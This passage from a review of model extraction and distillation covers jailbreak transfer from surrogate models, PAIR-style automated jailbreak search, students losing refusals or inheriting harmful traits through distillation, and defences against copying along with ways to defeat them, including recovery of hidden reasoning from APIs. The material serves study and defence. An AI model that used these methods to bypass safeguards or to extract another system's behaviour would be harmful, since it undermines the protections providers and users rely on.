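Gupta and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the uneven results. Imagine two networks that give identical answers but whose internal vectors are rotated relative to each other, much like the unknown matrix that hid the true weights of OpenAI's last layers. An altered input fools both networks equally, because they compute the same function. But suppose the attacker instead alters the internal vector directly, in the way that most affects the first network. If the vector has $H$ numbers and the rotation is random, the average size of the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

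$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4{,}096$ that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. A copy that matches the original's answers is therefore enough for attacks through the input, even if its internal workings differ.

Two 2024 studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that accept both pictures and text. Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures act on many of these models more like changes to their internal vectors than like text. However, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports bypassing the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro with images prepared using an open model.

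Even text attacks vary widely in how well they transfer. Gupta and colleagues prepared jailbreaks on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others, and a single attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Choosing a good surrogate is also difficult. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that an image classifier's resistance to attack did not predict how well attacks prepared on it would transfer.

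### Attacks that need no copy

An attacker can also search for a jailbreak on the target itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes PAIR, which uses a second language model to write prompts and revise them in response to the target's answers, often succeeding within about twenty queries. In Mu and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo 84% of the time, close to the best result with a copy. The main difference was that a detector flagged more of PAIR's queries, an average of 27.4 per harmful request compared with 3.1 for the attack with a copy. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists attacks prepared on a surrogate as one of three main kinds of jailbreak attack, alongside ready-made templates and searches run by another language model.

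Attackers can often use a freely downloadable model instead of a copy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, rotated among 20 downloadable image models while preparing each attack, and the resulting attacks also worked on commercial vision services. Some companies build their products by fine-tuning an open model, and *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the fine-tuned versions inherit the original's weaknesses. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on the public model without querying the company's product.

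In some cases, even a perfect copy of the target would be little more useful to an attacker than a different model. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) prepared multi-turn jailbreaks on several models and tested each jailbreak on all the models. The jailbreaks worked about as well on the other models as on the one used to prepare them.

Defenders can also use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that also worked on a 125-million-parameter model. The paper investigates whether a provider could catch jailbreaks by running prompts through small models before sending them to the main one.

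## Experiments that train a student on a language model's answers

In experiments since 2019, how much of a language model's ability a student gained by training on its answers has depended on what the student could already do and whether the answers included the model's reasoning.

### Copying BERT with nonsense queries

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT for four language tasks. To simulate an attack, they then trained a fresh BERT on each model's answers, without using any of the original training data. Some of their queries were random strings of words, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the sentiment classifier rated as 77% likely to be negative. Others used text from Wikipedia.

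| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original's score | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | Failed | 66.8 |
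| Yes-or-no questions, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | – | 72.7 |

The copy of the yes-or-no question model is weaker than its score suggests, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1. Using ten times as many random queries did not improve the copy of the sentiment model. Returning only labels, without probabilities, made the copies only slightly worse.

Nonsense queries were enough to copy the model because the attacker's model and the original both started from BERT, which had already learned a lot about English. The queries only had to convey the task. When Krishna and colleagues varied the attacker's starting point, they found that pretraining made extraction easier.

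### Students that learned the style

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, tried something similar with a general assistant. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 175 human-written examples and had it produce 52,000 new instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison judged by five of the researchers themselves, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89. The researchers warned that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

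Results like this led many people to think that cheap imitations would soon catch up with ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They didn't need the API, because users had already posted large numbers of ChatGPT conversations online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated around 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better.

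However, the imitation models did no better than their base models on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. Training on more imitation data didn't help.

The crowd workers had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also gave a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation model and 83% for a second ChatGPT answer. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% with imitation training. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave a neat list of differences that was completely wrong, and few crowd workers would have known. Gudibande and colleagues had also removed coding prompts because the workers couldn't judge them reliably, and the imitation models would probably have failed on those prompts. GPT-4's ratings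 were no more reliable than the workers' and followed the same trends.

Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. LLaMA 13B scored 20 on that benchmark without imitation data, 15 after training on the general conversations and 27 after training on the narrow set. ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow set closed nearly two thirds of the gap. Using a larger base model also helped more than adding general conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them.

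### What reasoning traces added

The base models and the training text soon improved. By early 2025, several models showed users their full reasoning traces, so a student could learn from these as well as the answers.

One of these models was R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes fine-tuning smaller open models on 800,000 samples made with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also trained one of the same base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

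| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

For a developer with a 32-billion-parameter model and access to R1's traces, distillation was clearly the better choice. This comparison excludes the cost of creating R1, which itself took large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The skills that distillation transfers can also be narrow. The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on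 science and programming.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. They had collected traces for 59,000 questions and chose the 1,000 for their difficulty, variety and good formatting. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the model's AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0. The score reached 56.7 when they also made the model reason longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The Gemini model scored 60.0.

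Training on all 59,000 examples used 56 times as much computing time and gave a score of 53.3%, one more problem out of 30. Training on 1,000 random examples gave only 36.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result the same way, but it presents s1 as its own work, so it isn't independent support.

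AIME scores are noisy because the test has so few problems. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a score of 16.7 for the same Qwen model before training, three problems lower than in *s1*. Their student reached 56.7 after training on 17,000 R1 traces, a gain too large to be noise. They got similar results with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

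Returns diminish at different rates for different students. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning data set, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter student. Scores kept rising as the data set grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, so they scaled it up to 1.2 million. The resulting model scored an average of 12.4 points higher than DeepSeek's distilled 7B model across 12 benchmarks. One simple way to get more data was to ask the teacher each question 16 times.

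### Does the reasoning have to be right?

Only 53.6% of the answers in the *s1* data set were correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers and found that none worked better than keeping every answer. Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, deliberately damaged them in different ways, and trained a separate student on each version. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

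| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from elsewhere | 52.0 |
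| All reasoning deleted, written solution kept | 49.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and its content hardly does. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. Training on correct traces raised the student's score 9.6 points above the base model's, and using traces with wrong answers reduced that gain by 3.2 points, or a third. A trace with a wrong answer may also contain many correct steps. Shuffling the steps, however, removed nearly all of the gain, so the student was evidently learning how one step follows from another, including how to notice a mistake and go back.

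The last row matters most for a copier because it shows that a student trained only on the polished solutions did worse than the untrained model. This may help explain why providers now hide the traces.

### Examples, grades and tasks

In all these experiments, the teacher wrote text for the student to imitate. Its other uses are in reinforcement learning, where it grades answers and writes tasks.

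DeepSeek used its own model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers to general questions. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It used them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good an answer is. Those pairs required at least 264,000 judgements, but the reward model can then score any number of new answers without further queries to V3. US companies, by contrast, accuse Chinese developers of using the US companies' models. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek relied on fixed rules, such as checking the final answer, because a model under training tends to exploit flaws in a learned grader.

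In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn programming questions from the website StackOverflow into tasks, each with instructions, files, a reference solution and tests. A second model reviewed the tests, and the researchers kept only tasks whose reference solution passed when they ran it. They used the tasks to collect examples for imitation, but reinforcement learning also needs tasks that a computer can check.

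Neither use lets the student skip its own practice. In the method behind R1, the student attempts each question $G$ times, and each attempt gets a reward $r_i$. Training then makes the attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

DeepSeek used 16 attempts at each problem. If 4 are right (reward 1) and 12 are wrong (reward 0), each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These advantages come from comparing the student's own attempts with each other. A purchased solution might be one the student would almost never write, and it doesn't show which of the student's own habits lead to mistakes.

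If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that question. The student therefore has to succeed occasionally, and imitating a teacher first can make it good enough to do so. In DeepSeek's early attempts to apply reinforcement learning directly, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on AIME, while larger models improved a lot. Small models can still benefit, though. A later run with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the standard version.

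Reinforcement learning also takes computing power that a copier can't get through an API. Training R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, this way took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. But a student trained this way isn't limited to what a teacher can demonstrate.

On-policy distillation combines the two approaches. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it, which gives more detailed feedback than a single right-or-wrong grade at the end. Scoring each token requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, so the method suits developers with open or in-house teachers better than customers of a commercial API. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) adds this kind of feedback to ordinary reinforcement learning, reduces its weight as the student catches up,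 and then removes the teacher.

### Coding and other tasks with many steps

An agent is a model that acts in steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The more steps a task has, the further the student can drift from the teacher's traces, which is the weakness of imitation that Thinking Machines pointed out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) therefore describes a shift in focus from collecting more traces to getting the teacher's guidance on situations the student reaches. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) reports that even this guidance becomes less useful as the student's early errors add up.

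*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a student with 1.7 billion parameters that learned to search the web from GPT-4.1's traces. GPT-4.1 made steady progress, but the student kept repeating similar searches that didn't work.

A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues collected 8,100 successful traces from each of four models on the same programming tasks and trained two Qwen students on each set. They tested all the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

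| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns per trace | 8B student's score | 32B student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The teacher that solved the most tasks produced the weakest student. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often each teacher inspected the relevant file or folder before acting. DeepSeek-V3.2 had done so before 13.4% of its actions, and Claude before only 2.5%. Longer traces weren't better in themselves, since among successful DeepSeek traces for the same tasks, training on the shortest gave slightly better results than training on the longest. A 32B student trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek traces scored 16.1, about the same as one trained on 8,100 successful Claude traces.

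To test this explanation, the researchers removed the turns with relevant inspections from the training data, and the 32B student's score fell from 20.6 to 17.2. Removing the same number of random turns lowered it only to 19.1. So inspection seems to matter, but it accounts for only part of the difference between teachers.

The design also puts Claude at a disadvantage because the comparison includes only tasks that all four teachers solved. It therefore can't measure what a student would gain from Claude's solutions to problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to solve, and those solutions are presumably what a copier would pay for.

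However, other experiments also suggest that a stronger model is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scored higher on the benchmarks. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a "small model learnability gap", in which a strong model's long reasoning is too complex for a small student, which learns better from a weaker teacher's shorter traces.

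Students remained well behind their teachers in all of these agent experiments. With 15,300 traces, Yang and colleagues' best student reached 24.3, seven times its score before training but well below the weakest teacher's 39.3. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that a coding model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces used all of its teacher's types of action, but more repetitively. Its successful runs had a 20.4% overlap with the teacher's, against 19.3% for its failed runs, a difference too small to show that imitating the procedure caused the success.

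### Whether refusals survive

A student sometimes also learns the original model's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic when trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because the models learned to decline certain requests as ChatGPT does.

Other students lost safeguards. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* reports that its student gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the base model before it was trained on the teacher's answers. These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that the teacher failed to refuse only 14% of the prompts.

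*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made students better at those tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The prompt templates used in training increased this harmful compliance. All the experiments used LoRA, and automated judges decided which answers were harmful. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe.

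The mixed results fit the medical paper's explanation that the training data lacked refusals. Public ChatGPT conversations contain many refusals, while a data set of solved mathematics problems contains almost none. A developer can deliberately include refusals, but the choice of teacher still matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) distilled reasoning about safety into students and found that their safety varied by teacher and had no simple relation to the teacher's size or ability.

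Bad tendencies can be hard to remove from a student. *Imprinting* (2026) compared students of an ordinary Qwen3-32B teacher with students of a version that accepted harm. Students of the second teacher remained less inclined to avoid harm even after the researchers filtered out revealing tokens or rewrote the responses. Later safety training didn't eliminate the difference either. The effect also appeared in a student from a different model family, Granite.

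### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. In their experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, which also showed when it was asked about things other than its favourite animal.

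Cloud and colleagues saw this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open Qwen model. But the trait didn't pass between models built on different base models. The numbers apparently carry a pattern that affects only a student whose parameters started out close to the teacher's. Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a concern for developers that distil their own models. A company that trains its own base model on a competitor's answers would start from different parameters. However, the Granite result in *Imprinting* suggests that tendencies can cross between model families when the training data consists of ordinary responses.

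Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to the fine-tuning method. It focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues left open how much more of a trait passes to the student when the teacher has more of it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) studies this question by suppressing the teacher's refusals to varying degrees, using the internal direction that controls them.

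## Tests of defences that alter or withhold outputs

A provider can try to make its answers less useful for training while keeping them useful to customers. This is difficult because a student model learns from the same text that customers read. An early defence, rounding the probabilities, hardly slowed the attacks on small classifiers. Newer defences change the wording of the answer or withhold the reasoning behind it.

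### Poisoned probabilities

The first defences of this kind protected classifiers that return probabilities. According to Diao and colleagues, Orekondy and others (2019) altered the probabilities to distort the copier's training as much as possible. Ma and others (2021) trained "nasty" teachers that spread their probabilities evenly over the wrong labels. In the earlier dog picture example, such a teacher would rate "wolf" no higher than "turtle", so the student would lose the information that soft labels normally add.

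Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DOGe* that defences designed against students that match the teacher's logits don't work against a copier who trains on text alone.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, interfere with the choice of each token instead. The provider can't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small open model as a proxy. It calculates once which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on a task such as mathematics, and saves a second copy of the proxy with that change. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, both copies rate every candidate. Tokens that the damaged copy finds likelier than the undamaged one get a bonus:

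$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log p_{\text{damaged}}(x)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{\epsilon}, \qquad q(x)\propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to the proxy, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, with $\tau = 1$. If the bonus $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the second token's probability rises to 0.4.

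The method works because training on a token makes it more probable. If a token is more probable in the damaged model, training on it tends to push a student towards the same damage. For small changes, the harm from training on a token and the token's gain in log probability under the damage are both proportional to $\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla\log p(x)$, where $\ell$ is the proxy's loss on the task. The provider can therefore rate the whole vocabulary by running two small models, without computing a gradient for every token.

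Savani and colleagues protected a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on its traces. The student performed worse than before distillation, while the teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly. Raising the sampling temperature instead, until the text was equally useless for training, reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe the trade-off as roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher.

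Few providers could accept that loss, and it doesn't include the damage to the text, which a benchmark misses if it checks only the final answer. In one published trace, from a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, the model repeats the word "fiber", outputs a claim that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, and then correctly calculates a painter's sales. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also reports cases where the model responded to English questions with reasoning in another language.

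### Retraining the last layer

DOGe builds the defence into the model. Li and colleagues retrain only the teacher's last layer. The training has two aims: to keep the answers right, and to move the teacher's predictions away from those of $N$ proxy students. Written as a loss to minimise, this is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_i\big)$$

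The second term applies only to the reasoning, so it doesn't directly distort the final answer. One proxy worked nearly as well as two. The defence adds no computation when the model runs, and it stays in place even if the developer releases the weights.

A 7-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy rose by 1.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell by 2.4 on a science test. Across four benchmarks, a Llama student scored 9 to 21 points lower than its comparison student, and a Gemma student 20 to 39 points lower. The paper describes the comparison student in one place as distilled from the ordinary teacher and in another as not distilled, so it's unclear whether copying the defended teacher was worse than not copying.

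The defence's strength, $\lambda$, is hard to set. A third of the default value gave modest protection, while about three times the default reduced both the teacher's and the student's performance to nearly zero. In typical successful traces, the teacher expressed more doubt and repeated its checks. In a failure that Li and colleagues call rare, the reasoning was meaningless and mixed languages, although the final answer was still correct.

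### Rewriting the reasoning

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning. To find instructions for the rewriter, they had a language model propose candidates, trained proxy students on the resulting rewrites, and kept the instructions that most reduced the students' performance. The most effective instruction was to use obscure, formal and densely technical language.

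The table shows accuracy on GSM8K before and after rewriting, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student.

| Teacher size | Rewriter size | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 120B | 88.8 → 91.6 | 57.7 → 8.6 |
| 7B | 20B | 88.8 → 89.3 | 57.7 → 23.6 |
| 7B | 7B | 88.8 → 88.1 | 57.7 → 30.2 |
| 120B | 120B | 93.5 → 93.3 | 54.5 → 19.9 |

The teacher improved because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. A provider can't count on this for its best model, since it has no better model to do the rewriting, but the last row suggests that the defence works without that advantage. A Qwen student's score fell from 74.9 to 13.6. Students trained on only the final answers did even worse on this benchmark, at 5.2 for Llama and 6.1 for Qwen, so discarding the rewritten reasoning does not defeat the defence.

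When Ma and colleagues told the teacher to write in the same obscure style from the start, students learned almost as well as from normal traces, so difficult vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the rewriter condenses or drops steps, which would fit the earlier finding that students learn little from traces with most of their steps deleted.

A language model rated samples of the text for coherence, naturalness and readability. The original traces averaged 4.01 out of 5, the rewritten ones 3.83, antidistillation sampling 2.71 and DOGe 2.40. The rewritten traces scored well above the other two defences, but the model's readability ratings may not match a customer's. The winning rewriting instruction asked for text that non-specialists would find unclear, and a customer who reads the reasoning to check an answer may well be a non-specialist.

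### How lossless is "lossless" sampling?

Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, the defence by Diao and colleagues that shares random numbers between accounts, has to recognise similar queries. The provider sorts queries into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the random seed, so every customer's third question about fractions uses the same seed.

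The test used a Qwen teacher with 397 billion parameters, which answered each training problem in ten different wordings. Queries in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time, to simulate imperfect sorting.

| Benchmark | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
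| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement they would have got from ordinary sampling. Using ten wordings of one problem also favours the defence, because a copier who asked ten different questions would have fewer near-duplicates to lose. In a test on image models with 50 accounts, moderately shared randomness barely hurt the student. The distance between its images and real ones, a standard measure of quality, rose from 8.5 to 9.2. Only complete sharing raised it substantially, to 29.8.

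"Lossless" is accurate for a customer with one account, but not for people who compare answers across accounts. For example, two companies that ask for a product name in similar words become more likely to get the same suggestion. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who evaluate a model through many accounts would see less variety, and propose giving them approved access without the shared seeds.

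A distiller that works out roughly how the provider groups queries can also adapt by sending all its similar questions through one account, where the answers stay independent. Diao and colleagues consider this difficult but offer no guarantee against it.

### Copiers who clean up the text or keep training

Most tests of these defences assume a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. *DistillGuard* (2026), a comparison of defences, tested only such copiers and therefore calls its results upper bounds on how much the defences protect. A more careful copier could, for example, check answers with a solver and discard the bad ones.

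Libon and colleagues weakened antidistillation sampling by deleting the repeated passages that its traces often contain. Training on the edited traces raised the student's accuracy significantly, and the method needs no extra queries or knowledge of the defence. They warn that a defence tested only against weak copiers can give companies and regulators false confidence and leave them worse off than if they had no defence. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), students that adapted to the defence scored roughly 50% higher than the usual tests suggested. Under this stricter test, a defence that took 1.6 times the teacher's normal running time came closer to the leading one, which took 2.9 times.

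Defences that rewrite traces withstand simple cleaning better. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing the rewritten traces made them even less useful, since it broke up their structure further. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that its changes of style also survived a stronger paraphraser that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs. The defence in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace, in an attempt to keep copiers from noticing anything to clean.

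A bigger problem is that distillation is rarely the last stage of training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen student on traces protected by antidistillation sampling, at settings where the teacher lost 10%, 30% or 86% of its accuracy, and then gave it reinforcement learning. Right after distillation, the protected traces had hurt the student. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings almost caught up with one trained on clean traces, and they outperformed a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher was nearly useless.

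This fits the earlier point that imitation gives a student the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs. A defence that lowers the student's accuracy without eliminating those successes mostly delays the copier. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics problems and students of at most 3 billion parameters, and they didn't test DOGe or trace rewriting this way.

### The same defences against different attacks

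How well a defence works may also depend on how the copier collects and uses the answers. To test this, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, built a benchmark of six attacks and ten defences. They tested the three defences that try to spoil the answers for training against three of the attacks. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the student started from Qwen2.5-7B, and each copier had 1,000 queries.

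The SeqKD attack trains the student directly on the teacher's answers. QEDKS does the same but generates its own questions, including follow-ups to earlier answers. SODA trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers over its own. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
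| SeqKD | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

Trace rewriting was the only defence that lowered the score in all three cases, each time by less than a point. Antidistillation sampling clearly weakened one attack, and DOGe changed the score by at most about one point. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, so most of these differences could be noise.

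These results differ greatly from the 49-point drop that Ma and colleagues measured, and differences in experimental design explain much of the gap. Ma and colleagues trained on reasoning about mathematics problems for four rounds and tested on similar problems. In the benchmark, 80% of the shared pool of queries were general requests from users, and SeqKD made a single pass through 1,000 answers, or about 31 updates to the student. Even without a defence, the SeqKD student's answers hardly resembled the teacher's, so a defence had little learning to disrupt. QEDKS, the one attack that antidistillation sampling hurt, trained for longer and at a higher learning rate. The benchmark is good evidence that a defence's success against one attack doesn't carry over to others, but weak evidence about campaigns with millions of queries.

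### What students learn from summaries

Providers of the leading models mostly withhold reasoning instead of corrupting it. Hiding the reasoning and returning a summary looks like a strong defence, since student models trained only on polished solutions did badly in earlier experiments. Anthropic has apparently also tried deception. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, in which the API silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions.

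Javaheri and colleagues tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They trained a small Llama student on material derived from the summaries and final answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For Claude and GPT, this student performed about as well as one trained on the full hidden traces. They had no full traces from Gemini to make the same comparison. In a parallel test with an open teacher, the student trained from summaries was behind the one trained on full traces after distillation, but caught up on the harder problems after reinforcement learning.

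The three companies approved publication. The same limits on model size and subject apply here, and nobody has shown that a summary of a much harder problem would be as informative. But a useful summary has to contain the main steps, and those seem to be what a student model needs. Summaries still have other benefits, such as leaving out passwords that the model has read.

### Encrypted reasoning and preserved thinking

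A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, so the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send this reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. The customer's software returns it with the next message. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reported the recovery of hidden reasoning from all three companies' APIs. The length of the recovered text closely tracked the number of reasoning tokens the APIs had reported.

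Distillation was only one of the risks. Developers often publish their session logs, unaware that the encrypted blocks may contain passwords or personal information. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post that all the providers acknowledged the report and that the researchers could not repeat the attacks afterwards.

Anthropic has since restricted what customers can do with these blocks. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a block of reasoning are the same as when the model produced it, and rejects the request if they differ. Anthropic says that editing earlier parts of a conversation is a common technique in illicit distillation. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026,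 because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

Honest developers also edit conversations. Their software may shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task, and any of these edits can now cause an error. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed, but the model may then write many more tokens, which they pay for. Anthropic offers its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, some still in beta, and points out that unedited conversations are cheaper and faster to process.

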